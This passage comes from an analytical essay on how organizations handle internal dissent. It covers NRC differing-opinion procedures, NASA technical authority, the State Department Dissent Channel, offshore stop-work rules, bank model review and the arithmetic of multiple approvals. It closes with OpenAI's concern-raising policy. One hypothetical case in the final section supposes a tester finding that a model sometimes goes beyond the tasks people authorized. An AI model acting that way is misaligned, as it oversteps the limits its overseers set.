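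An employee who loses has 15 business days to appeal to the executive director for operations (the agency's most senior staff official) or, in some cases, to the Commission. Contractors can't appeal. The agency aims to finish the appeal within 77 business days. It doesn't need to convene a new panel, and the decision is final. If every stage took its full time, the process would last 227 business days, or about eleven months.

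The directive has no general rule that suspends a disputed position while the panel examines it, so the position generally stays in force during those months. If an employee believes that the agency has licensed an unsafe reactor, for example, the reactor usually keeps running while she argues her case. Officials can act sooner if the opinion seems to raise an immediate danger to the public.

### Earthquakes at Diablo Canyon

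Michael Peck used both procedures. He had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In January 2011, the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, gave the agency a study of nearby faults, one of which geologists had discovered in 2008. The study estimated that three of the faults could shake the ground harder than the earthquake assumed in one of the plant's original safety analyses. Peck concluded that the company had to either prove that its essential equipment would still work or shut down the reactors.

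The agency disagreed because the plant also had to withstand a larger earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri, and the newly estimated shaking was within what the Hosgri analysis allowed for. Peck replied that this analysis used more lenient assumptions, so it couldn't replace the stricter one.

In January 2012, he filed a non-concurrence on an inspection report, and the agency kept its position. In July 2013, he filed a differing professional opinion. A panel examined it, and in May 2014 the head of the NRC's reactor office ruled against him. Mark Satorius, the executive director for operations, rejected his appeal that September. The agency did not order the reactors to shut down during the fourteen months between the July filing and the rejection of the appeal. It then published the file.

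Peck received nearly everything that standing can provide, but he still lost. No damaging earthquake has occurred since then, but such earthquakes are rare, so this doesn't prove he was wrong. Unlike mere thanks from a manager, the written answers reduced a broad worry about faults to one question that another engineer could examine: whether the Hosgri analysis could stand in for the stricter one.

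A more recent objection also failed. NRC staff proposed changes to routine reactor inspections, including new criteria for deciding whether an inspector's finding is more than minor, and their paper recorded a non-concurrence about the criteria. The Commission approved the changes, including the new criteria, on 25 March 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). These two cases are too few to show how dissenters usually fare.

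### Few filings and a faster clock

Staff rarely use these procedures. In 2014, the NRC reported that employees had filed 28 differing professional opinions since 2004. It had decided 24, one filer had withdrawn, and the other three were presumably still open. These figures don't show how often the NRC changed its position in a filer's favor.

Mike King, the executive director for operations, estimated in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) that in recent years staff have used the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer in total, among thousands of decisions. A low number could mean that colleagues settle most disputes in conversation or that most dissenters consider filing pointless. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a review for the agency's enforcement office, also concluded that filings can rise or fall for good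 or bad reasons, so their number doesn't measure whether the procedures work.

The review collected more than 400 complaints and worries about the procedures, and the agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness. In 2025, Lutz and Cole heard similar complaints from former commissioners, managers and staff, who said that differing opinions sometimes took years. One participant blamed managers who "aren't technical enough to quash staff", although the procedure is meant to give staff a hearing. Lutz and Cole's publisher, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wants faster licensing of new reactors, but their interviewees also defended the procedure. A former branch chief said that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without it.

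In March 2026, the agency cut its time goals sharply, under pressure from a 2024 law and a presidential order to speed up its work:

| Procedure | Before March 2026 | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days in practice | 11 to 15 business days |
| Differing professional opinion | 135 business days as a goal, often missed | 11 to 21 business days |

The agency expects to save time in three ways. Employees assigned to a case will work on nothing else until they finish it. Someone will first check whether the agency has already answered the same objection. A new screening tool will rank cases by their importance for safety, and the more important ones will get more resources. King told Nuclear News that none of this would make the reviews less thorough. In two trials, both non-concurrences, the process averaged 7.5 business days.

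A faster answer matters a lot to a dissenter because it is more likely to arrive while the decision is still open. Having examiners work full time on a case should also shorten the wait without shortening the examination. But the agency now aims to finish the entire process for a differing opinion within 21 business days, when the panel used to have 75 for its report alone. Peck's dispute involved geology, structural engineering and decades of licensing documents. The quick handling of two non-concurrences is little evidence that the agency could examine a case like his properly in a month.

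A more basic problem with the screening tool is that ranking a case by its importance for safety can mean deciding part of the dispute before anyone has examined it, since many technical dissents are about how dangerous something is. If an engineer argues that her colleagues have underestimated a risk and the screener relies on their estimate, her case will get less attention because of the error she reported. NASA's "mandatory need" test for pictures of Columbia had the same flaw. The remedy in both cases is to start from what could happen if the filer is right.

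The agency introduced the shorter deadlines while it was rewriting much of its rulebook. In a letter of 18 September 2026, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents affected by the presidential order. They asked for every non-concurrence and differing opinion about the changes, along with management's responses, within 15 days. The procedures produce written records, so members of Congress could ask for particular files instead of relying on people's memories of spoken objections.

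### Fear of using the procedure

An employee with full standing may still not file if she expects to suffer for it. In a 2015 survey, 68 percent of the regulator's staff said they could raise any concern without fear. About a third did not agree, even though the agency expects the companies it regulates to let their own workers speak freely.

The year before, the NRC published figures on the differing-opinion procedure in particular, which showed that 15 percent of staff would have been unwilling to use it. Some accounts give 15 percent as the share who were willing, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because the agency itself stated that they were unwilling and that most employees would use the procedure. In the same figures, 18 percent worried that filing might harm their careers and 46 percent were unsure, so at most 36 percent were confident that it wouldn't.

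It is not surprising that so many employees were unsure. Only two or three opinions were filed a year, so most employees had probably never met anyone who had filed one, and a single story about a filer who missed a promotion could influence hundreds of people.

People who had filed were more positive. The agency surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, eight said they had been treated fairly, and six had received an award. But the survey left out everyone who had quit or retired, including anyone who left because of how managers treated them, so it is better evidence that filing can go well than that it usually does.

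The claim that every filer surveyed in 2016 suffered retaliation may rest on a single respondent. If so, it shows that retaliation could happen, but not how common it was.

In 2018, NRC staff completed a study of retaliation against colleagues who raised concerns. The agency's executive director accepted seven of its nine recommendations, according to NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*. One was to set up neutral fact-finding for employees who said they had faced retaliation for using the agency's procedures for raising concerns. The agency now has a policy for handling such allegations, and employees can also go to its inspector general or make a claim under the nuclear employee-protection law. Progress has been modest at best, since the same report describes survey trends on willingness to use the procedures as neutral to slightly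 positive.

### NASA's Formal Dissent

NASA's procedure moves a dispute up the chain of command instead of sending it to a panel. The dissenter and the person she disagrees with write a joint statement of the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasoning, and what each recommends. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. If time is short, they can present the case in person and complete the documents afterwards. A dissenter who loses can appeal level by level up to the Administrator, who heads the agency.

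The joint statement requires both sides to agree on the facts, so two engineers may discover that they were using different test data. A manager who reads both positions side by side also can't easily rely on a trusted subordinate's version. A joint statement might have helped Rodney Rocha, whose request for pictures of Columbia reached the shuttle's managers without his reasons. But nobody outside the chain of command has to examine the dispute unless it also involves NASA's separate technical authority, and there is no fixed deadline for an answer.

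In 2006, NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled two senior officials' objections to a shuttle launch and gave his reasons. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, had opposed launching Discovery because foam might break away from parts of the fuel tank. Griffin argued that the foam threatened the shuttle more than its crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station if inspections found damage, and that waiting would put more schedule pressure on later flights. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their opposition but accepted that the crew could take refuge on the station. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

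Whether or not Griffin was right, he answered the objection, which was about losing the vehicle. Anyone who doubted him could check whether the station had enough supplies for the extra people. Scolese and O'Connor were among the most senior officials at NASA, whereas a junior engineer would have had to get through several levels before reaching Griffin.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

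The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, when many American diplomats opposed their government's policy in Vietnam. William Rogers, who later chaired the Challenger commission, was Secretary of State at the time. Errors in foreign policy, like those in hazardous engineering work, can kill people who had no say in them.

A diplomat who disagrees with a policy and can't get a hearing through the usual routes sends a message to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's internal advisers. They pass it to senior officials and must give the author a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The department's rules forbid retaliation. There is no independent panel and no appeal, and the messages are meant to stay inside the government.

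On 13 July 2021, 23 diplomats at the American embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. They urged the department to prepare faster for an evacuation. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, read the message and had a reply sent. Kabul fell on 15 August, before 30 working days had passed.

It is hard to tell whether the message changed anything. The White House announced evacuation flights for Afghan interpreters on 14 July, too soon for the message to have prompted them. Some of what the diplomats asked for was therefore already under way, and the rest was constrained by the withdrawal date the president had set. The diplomats reached the right person quickly, which the Columbia engineers did not, but they couldn't give him more time to act.

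| Procedure | Who examines the dissent | Time goal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | Managers in the same chain of command | 11 to 15 business days | None, but the employee can file a differing opinion later |
| Differing professional opinion | A panel under the 2023 directive; the head of the office decides | 11 to 21 business days | Executive director or Commission, for employees only |
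| NASA's Formal Dissent | The next level of management | No fixed number of days | Level by level up to the Administrator |
| Dissent Channel | The Secretary of State's policy advisers | 30 to 60 working days | None |

All four give the dissenter a record and a reply. They differ most in how far removed the examiner is from the decision, and the differing professional opinion is the best of them in that respect.

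### Paperwork that changes nothing

A cynic could say that these procedures only make dissenters feel heard. On this view, dissenters fill in a form, a panel meets, a senior official explains why the agency was right, and the reactor keeps running. Managers can then cite the procedure as proof that they welcome criticism.

Some of the regulator's own people seem to support the cynical view. Senior managers interviewed for Harrison's review largely agreed that the agency would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to express their views. Participants in the workshop described by Lutz and Cole said that some filers only want their view on record and aren't trying to overturn anything.

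A procedure that never changed a decision would not make dissent matter, even if its replies were courteous. Harrison also sets a stricter test, based on what he calls a "viable" view, one that would substantially change a decision or its basis under the right conditions. The procedures help only if the person who holds such a view chooses to file and the process then reaches an appropriate decision. He warns that if filers conclude the process can't do that, they and their colleagues may not try again.

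Counting reversals would still underestimate the effect of the procedures. A manager who knows that an employee can demand a written answer has a reason to take her seriously in their first conversation, and a dispute resolved there doesn't appear in the statistics. The count can also miss successful filings. Under the 2023 directive, if the decision-maker agrees with the filer at an early stage, the filer withdraws the opinion and the agency closes the case. In a table of outcomes, that case would look the same as one in which the filer gave up.

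A losing opinion can also be useful later. Participants in the workshop valued having a record in case a similar issue came up again. If an inspector finds new evidence about the same fault ten years later, she can check whether the reasons for rejecting the earlier argument still hold. This only works if other people can find the file. The NRC posts closed cases on an internal site and may publish a file if the filer asks. The US Food and Drug Administration got better staff survey results after it made differing opinions more visible, according to Harrison, although a survey can't establish that its decisions improved.

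Of the nine filers who answered the NRC's questions by 2014, seven thought the process had added value to the final decision. The sample is small and favourable, but filers would have had little reason to say this if the process had been only a ritual. The agency also ordered a panel to review every opinion filed since 1994 and identify those that had helped the agency or public safety without proper recognition (NRC, *Differing Professional Views or Opinions*, 2002).

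The agency could answer the cynic better by publishing what happened to each opinion, including whether its position changed, whether it ordered further work, and whether filers who withdrew had been persuaded or had given up. Most of this information should exist, because the 2023 directive already has officials record follow-up actions and tell the filer when they are complete. The cynic would be right if strong objections fared as badly as weak ones.

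The cynic has a stronger case about timing. A manager who wants to end discussion of an objection in a meeting can tell the objector to file it, then go ahead while the examiners work. Even the NRC's new goals are too slow for a decision due the next day. Boisjoly had less than a day to stop the Challenger launch, so Thiokol could have promised him a reasoned answer within 11 business days and kept that promise by replying two weeks after the accident.

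## The power to delay or stop a decision

No rule required anyone to answer Boisjoly's objection before Challenger launched. Rules that give dissenters influence over a decision vary in how much they give.

### From advice to veto

In the chemical plant example, the manager wants to start up tomorrow and the engineer doubts the relief valve. The plant's rules could put her in any of five positions:

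| Degree of influence | What the manager must do | Can he start up tomorrow if she objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing, though he may listen | Yes |
| Required consultation | Ask for her view before deciding | Yes |
| Required reply | Answer her objection with reasons | Yes, unless the reply has to come first |
| Hold | Wait until someone has resolved her objection | Only if someone resolves it by then |
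| Veto | Obtain her consent | No |

Even required consultation would have helped during Columbia's last flight. If Linda Ham had needed to consult the engineers analysing the damage before closing the matter, she would have found out that they wanted pictures of the wing.

A hold is the first degree of power that protects the engineer from an answer that comes too late. Its strength depends on who can lift it. The launch constraint on the shuttle's booster seals was weak because Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, could waive it himself. For the same reason, the plant manager shouldn't be able to lift a hold on his own start-up. If only the engineer can lift it, she has a veto. The decision should rest with someone more senior who hasn't promised anyone a start date, with a deadline based on how long it takes to test a valve.

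A hold can still become a veto if the opportunity expires. If a two-week review makes a spacecraft miss its launch window for Mars, the mission has to wait about 26 months for the next one.

An engineer's veto over a start-up can be a *required approval*, meaning the start-up can't begin until she signs, or a *right to stop*, meaning it goes ahead unless she intervenes. The right to stop is harder to use because she has to interrupt colleagues who are already working. It also doesn't help when she is ill or hasn't heard about the start-up.

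### Formal and real authority

The table describes the powers that the rules grant, but the people who hold them may not control the outcome. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. They attribute the gap to differences in what people know.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects, some of them very bad. Each tries to find out what the projects would yield, and the superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever he recommends. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal, because their interests overlap enough to make it a better choice than picking a project without information. He therefore has real authority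 with probability (1 − E) × e. If she has time to understand one proposal in five and he understands nine in ten, he controls 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of the decisions, although she could overrule him every time.

A safety reviewer with a veto over launches is in the position of the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. If she is responsible for too many launches, or receives the documents the night before, she will sign most of what the launch team sends her. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates. They give the example of company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives and then have little choice but to approve it. For the same reason, an adviser with no formal power can decide a great deal if the manager trusts her and has no time to check her advice.

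Fear can also make a right to stop a decision ineffective, because people don't dare use it. A reviewer may fully understand a danger and sign off anyway because the launch director will have a say in her next job.

Thiokol's managers had something close to a veto over the Challenger launch, but they gave it up after NASA objected to their using it.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a veto is real. A reviewer who has never refused a plan may be too frightened or too busy to refuse one, or people may fix their plans before sending them to her because they know she would otherwise refuse. Outsiders can learn more by finding out whether anyone has changed a plan to satisfy her, and what happened to the last person who refused one.

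### A right to stop that nobody used

Offshore drilling workers have one of the broadest rights to stop work. *Stop-work authority* allows anyone on a rig, however junior, to halt a job that looks dangerous. Since 2013, American offshore regulations have required operators to grant it to all personnel, without fear of reprisal, when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work resumes when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger is over, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

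Many companies, including BP and Transocean, had such policies before the regulations required them. In 2010, BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico with Transocean's rig, Deepwater Horizon. On the evening of 20 April, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They released the pressure and watched whether it built up again. It did repeatedly, reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe, which suggested a leak.

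One supervisor attributed the reading to a harmless "bladder effect". The crew repeated the test through a different pipe, saw no flow and accepted the result. A colleague recalled that another supervisor, Wyman Wheeler, was convinced something was wrong, but Wheeler's shift ended. At about 9:30 p.m., the drillers noticed another odd reading and stopped the pumps to investigate. By then, oil and gas were entering the well. The explosions that followed killed 11 people.

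In its 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the federal offshore regulator concluded that the crew's failure to stop work after multiple warnings was a contributing cause. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that it had found no expert who accepted the bladder effect. The commission also described a survey from the month before the blowout, in which 46 percent of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The rig also scored relatively well on many aspects of safety management, and the survey doesn't show that anyone kept quiet out of fear on 20 April, the day of the blowout.

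Lack of understanding probably explains more. The people who accepted the test seem to have believed their explanation, and a worker who doubted it would have had to contradict experienced supervisors about the physics of a well. Stop-work authority works much better against a hazard anyone can see, such as a frayed cable overhead, than against a misread test. Carrying on was also the default, because the crew only had to accept the result themselves before taking the next step. If someone onshore had needed to see the pressure readings and approve them first, the crew would have had to explain the 1,400 pounds to a person who hadn't been part of that evening's argument.

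NASA made a similar promise to its staff before the Columbia accident. Its officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The Board found that this didn't match reality, and that people sometimes disregarded the "time-outs" employees called for safety reasons.

### NASA's technical authority

A power to refuse is more likely to be real if it belongs to people whose job is to examine the danger and whose careers don't depend on the project. After the Challenger accident, the Presidential Commission recommended that NASA set up a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that its head never got that direct authority and that safety staff still depended for their funding on the programs and centers they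 checked.

By 2003, a program's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy" from a NASA center. The shuttle program also controlled its own schedule, costs, technical requirements and *waivers* (permissions not to meet a requirement). NASA listed 4,222 possible failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36 percent of these waivers had gone ten years without a review.

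The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical engineering authority for the shuttle. Only this body would be able to grant waivers from technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct control over the shuttle program's safety staff.

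The Board had seen this separation in the US Navy, where the people responsible for the technical requirements for submarines and reactors don't manage budgets and schedules. The Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Board also looked at the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies that rockets are ready before the US Air Force launches them. About 2.9 percent of the launches it verified failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. The rockets and their operators differed in other ways, so verification may explain only part of this gap.

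NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe them as the agency's response to the Board's first recommendation. The authority passes from the Administrator through the agency's chief engineer, safety chief and chief medical officer to the directors of its centers, according to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*. The center directors delegate it to selected people who work with particular programs and projects.

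Suppose a project manager wants to fly a part that doesn't meet an engineering standard. Unlike Mulloy, who could lift his own launch constraint, he needs approval from the technical authority responsible for that standard. If she refuses, he has to change the part or take the disagreement to more senior people, who can uphold her refusal, overrule her, or pass the disagreement further up. The manager remains responsible for the project's safety and success throughout.

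Who controls a chief engineer's salary and promotion matters as much as her title. NASA's *Safety, Security, and Mission Services*, a budget document, lists the headquarters offices that run the three technical authorities under an account for shared services, separate from the programs. A chart in NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, an older briefing, shows engineering authority running from a project's chief engineer through the center's engineering director to the center director. A parallel line runs from the project managers to headquarters. On that chart, the chief engineer's superiors in the engineering line are outside the project, which should make it harder for an annoyed project manager to hold back her promotion.

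The separation is less complete than the Board wanted. Center directors hold technical authority, but they also have an interest in keeping their centers supplied with program work. In 2017, NASA began reviewing whether technical authority met the Board's intent (NASA, *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, 2018). The council that received the review decided to leave the structure and the independent funding unchanged (*Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo*, 2018).

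The Administrator can overrule everyone. In 2006 Michael Griffin, then Administrator, overruled the objections of two officials whose posts head two of the three authorities. They could stop managers below them but could only advise Griffin.

### Effective challenge in banks

US bank supervisors have tried to describe what gives a critic influence. Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to keep, and an error in a model can cost a great deal of money. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) made *effective challenge* a guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

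The supervisors thought that this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has better incentives if she is separate from the people who built the model and if the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. She needs technical skill to find the faults. Her influence comes from explicit authority, her stature in the bank and support from higher management. If any of these is missing, the others may achieve little. For example, if nobody has to listen to a skilled reviewer, the bank can keep using a model despite her criticism.

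The Federal Reserve and OCC also warned against relying on a model's users to criticize it. Users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, so a lending department will probably complain sooner about a model that rejects too many borrowers than about one that accepts too many.

On 17 April 2026, the banking agencies replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps effective challenge but describes it differently. Reviewers now need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". "Standing" here means a person's position in the bank, not a right to a hearing. The agencies replaced incentives with independence and dropped the advice about pay, but they still mention conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who check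 them.

The new guidance is also weaker in practice. The agencies say they won't criticize a bank for not following it, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. They expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are new and changing quickly, so a bank that uses a frontier laboratory's model has to develop its own controls.

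An alternative to a hold is to go ahead with limits or closer monitoring. Banks usually check a model before using it, but the Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent need may not allow this. A bank can then limit how it uses the model or monitor its performance more closely until the check is complete. The plant manager could similarly start up at a pressure low enough to be safe even if the relief valve sticks. If the engineer agrees that the lower pressure is safe, this would respect her objection, and he would not lose the whole day.

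### The arithmetic of approvals

Giving more reviewers a veto should stop more unsafe launches, but it will also stop more safe ones. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), comparing organizations where everyone must approve a project with those where any one person can approve it alone. In 1993, the political scientist Larry Heimann applied similar reasoning to NASA and the Challenger accident.

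Suppose each reviewer approves 95 percent of safe launches and 30 percent of unsafe ones. If three reviewers judge independently and all must approve, an unsafe launch has a 2.7 percent chance of going ahead (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). A safe launch has an 85.7 percent chance (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so the reviewers block 14.3 percent of safe launches.

If 2 percent of launches are unsafe, a program that proposes 1,000 launches has 20 unsafe ones and 980 safe ones:

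| Rule | Unsafe launches that go ahead (of 20) | Safe launches blocked (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 6.0 | 49 |
| Any one of three can approve | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| Two of three must approve | 4.3 | 7 |
| All three must approve | 0.5 | 140 |

Moving from one reviewer to three who must all agree prevents about 5.5 unsafe launches and blocks about 91 more safe ones, or about 17 for each unsafe launch prevented. The two extra reviewers are therefore worth having, salaries aside, if an unsafe launch does more harm than about 17 needless blocks. That condition is easily met when a block means a few days' delay and an unsafe launch could kill a crew. Requiring three approvals would not make sense for decisions where a mistake does little harm.

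The third reviewer adds less protection than the second, which the average does not show. Adding the second prevents 4.2 unsafe launches and results in about 47 more blocks, or 11 for each unsafe launch prevented. Adding the third prevents only another 1.3 and results in about 44 more blocks, or 35 for each. A fourth would result in 111 blocks for each unsafe launch prevented. If an organization adds a signature after every accident, each new signature will eventually result in a large number of blocks for every unsafe launch it prevents.

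The result also depends on how often launches are unsafe. If one in 1,000 is unsafe, adding the two reviewers is worthwhile only when an unsafe launch is more than about 340 times as bad as a block. If one in ten is unsafe, the threshold falls to about three times as bad. People may disagree about how many reviewers a launch needs because they disagree about how dangerous launches are.

Three reviewers deciding by majority vote let through fewer unsafe launches than one reviewer would and block far fewer safe ones, but a lone dissenter is always outvoted. Giving each reviewer a veto instead stops another 3.8 unsafe launches and blocks about 133 more safe ones, or about 35 for each extra unsafe launch stopped. On these figures, a single well-informed objector should be able to stop a launch if an accident would be more than 35 times as bad as blocking a safe launch.

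### Three signatures from one source

All of this assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, but they often read the same test report, talk to the same engineers and answer to the same boss.

Suppose that on 20 percent of unsafe launches, an error in the shared test report misleads all three reviewers. On the other 80 percent, each reviewer independently has a 12.5 percent chance of missing the danger. Each still passes 30 percent of unsafe launches overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so checking the reviewers one at a time would reveal no difference. But all three now pass an unsafe launch 20.2 percent of the time, instead of 2.7 percent. If their false alarms remain independent, they still block 14.3 percent of safe launches. The two extra reviewers are then justified only if an unsafe launch is at least as bad as about 46 needless blocks, up from 17.

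A shared boss can do similar damage. If he gets all three reviewers to approve one unsafe launch in ten, and they judge independently on the rest, the share of unsafe launches that gets through rises from 2.7 to 12.4 percent. If they always follow him, three reviews give no more protection than one.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, before the accident, a single official at Johnson Space Center held four safety roles, representing the center, the shuttle program and headquarters. He advised the program's manager on safety and also ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was supposed to assess his own work independently. An organization chart would have shown several checks, even though one person held all four roles.

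The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider what happens when several models rely on the same assumptions or data, because one error can then affect them all. Human reviewers can share an error in the same way, so organizations should vary the evidence as well as the people. One reviewer could order her own test of the valve while another talks to the supplier. They should also write down their conclusions before they meet, because a confident first speaker can sway the others.

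Independent checking is expensive. The Aerospace Corporation could do it for the Air Force's rockets partly because it had 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. NASA's safety staff before Columbia lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses. In the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's view, they could either rubber-stamp the program's work or argue in a meeting where the other side almost always knew more. A safety committee at an AI company that learns about a model only from the team that wants to release it would face the same choice.

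### Paralysis, shared blame and capture

Vetoes can cause paralysis. If ten independent reviewers must all agree, and each is as accurate as those in the example, about 40 percent of safe launches would fail to get approval. Delay can also be dangerous, for instance if engineers keep an old machine running while they wait for its replacement.

It is best to keep vetoes few and narrow. A technical authority at NASA can refuse a waiver from a requirement in her field, but that doesn't entitle her to stop a mission because she thinks it is a waste of money. Many more people can have the right to a short hold, which causes little delay if someone senior has to settle it within a day. What happens after a refusal also matters. In the model, every block is final, but most real ones end when someone tests or replaces the part. The Navy runs a large fleet with strict control of waivers, although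 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that its submarine safety program was relatively immune to budget pressure. A company that might run out of money has less room for caution.

Reviewers may also work less carefully when they know that others will check too, each assuming that someone else has read the appendix. If carelessness led each of the three to pass 60 percent of unsafe launches instead of 30, together they would still pass only 21.6 percent, less than one careful reviewer would. But if each passed more than about 67 percent, the three together would pass more unsafe launches than one careful reviewer, and they might also cause more delay.

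Making each reviewer answerable for a particular question gives her a reason to read the details, but it also means losing the benefit of having several people check the same thing. If one person checks the seals, another the software and a third the crew's health, each is checked only once. NASA's three technical authorities divide the work partly in this way, so three signatures don't mean that three people have examined every danger. For the few failures that would kill everyone aboard, it is worth having two people answer the same question separately, and telling each that she alone will sign her answer.

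Responsibility also has to remain with the person who wants to go ahead. Otherwise he can send a weak plan to the reviewers and blame them if it fails. NASA formally addresses this with a rule that the project manager remains responsible, but after an accident, investigators would still have to divide the blame between the manager who proposed the waiver and the engineer who approved it.

*Capture* happens when reviewers come to serve the people they are supposed to check, usually without being bribed. A reviewer who has lunch with the launch team every day, depends on its budget and hopes to join it next year will find its arguments persuasive. NASA had placed quality inspectors at Kennedy Space Center inside the department that prepared shuttles for flight, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board worried that they would become too "familiar" with the work. A veto makes capture more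 tempting, because people can ignore a reviewer who only gives advice. The holder of a veto can also abuse it, for instance by refusing to sign until her own department gets more staff.

Separate funding and a separate line of promotion reduce the pressure on reviewers, and moving them between projects every few years keeps them from getting too close to one team. But if a reviewer comes from another center and knows nobody, the team may have no influence over her, but she may also not understand what she is approving. Aghion and Tirole also point out that subordinates may tell a superior less if they fear that she will use what she learns to overrule them. Engineers who expect a reviewer to stop their project may no longer mention small worries to her at lunch. The right to inspect test records without asking anyone would help, but she would still miss the doubts that nobody wrote down.

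## What AI laboratories' rules give their employees

NASA created its technical authorities only after it had lost two shuttles and two public investigations had identified what was wrong. No such investigation has led a frontier AI laboratory to reorganize. Apart from the reporting process that California's SB 53 requires, each company largely decides for itself who may object to a model and how to handle the objection.

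Suppose a tester at a laboratory finds that a new model sometimes goes beyond the tasks people have authorized. Her colleagues blame a faulty test. The company plans to release the model in eight days, but she thinks it should wait. Her options depend largely on which laboratory she works for.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

The most detailed published rules are in OpenAI's (2026) Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January. They apply to everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors. *AI safety concerns* have their own category, which covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include weak safeguards, new risks from a model's capabilities, gaps in testing or launch procedures, and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks. The tester's concern clearly qualifies,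 and she doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule or that more than 50 people could die.

OpenAI wants her to start with ordinary discussions among researchers and launch teams, because judging such a concern takes a lot of context. If that fails, or if she feels uncomfortable, she can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a reporting service Compliance manages. She can stay anonymous on the Integrity Line and still answer questions, which is hard to do with an anonymous note.

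Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts to determine whether the right decision-makers are making, or have made, the decision with sufficient information. If so, Compliance can leave the matter there. Otherwise, it may take the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The tester can't insist on any of these referrals. OpenAI states that the process is not a formal investigation.

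Asking whether the right people have the facts is useful. On the night before the Challenger launch, nobody made sure that Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, knew about the O-rings. But the question doesn't help when a well-informed person judges badly. If an OpenAI executive has read the tester's results and dismissed them too quickly, Compliance could conclude that the process worked.

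The policy sets deadlines only for reports of misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge these within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. For some kinds of report, it may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case. OpenAI tells people who report safety concerns when the review has ended, but it sets no deadline for doing so and does not promise to give reasons. It warns that some people may not be fully satisfied, since colleagues can disagree about safety in good faith.

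OpenAI treats intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct, so an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether someone broke a rule. A dangerous plan that follows every rule counts only as a safety concern. This gives the tester an incentive to accuse a colleague of breaking the rules on purpose, because that could lead to a firmer process than arguing that the colleague had misread a test.

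OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, to include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs some exclusion of this kind, or nobody who had raised a concern could get a bad review. But a manager who resents the tester's report could give her a low rating and call it honest feedback. OpenAI's policy has no equivalent of the contributing-factor test in nuclear law.

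The policy also lists conduct that employees should report, including unauthorized disclosure of confidential information and use of unapproved communication channels. Both resemble OpenAI's accusations against the researchers it dismissed in October. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it still forbids except in legally protected disclosures. An employee who wants a second opinion from an outside expert may struggle to tell the two apart.

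### An outside assessment of the policy

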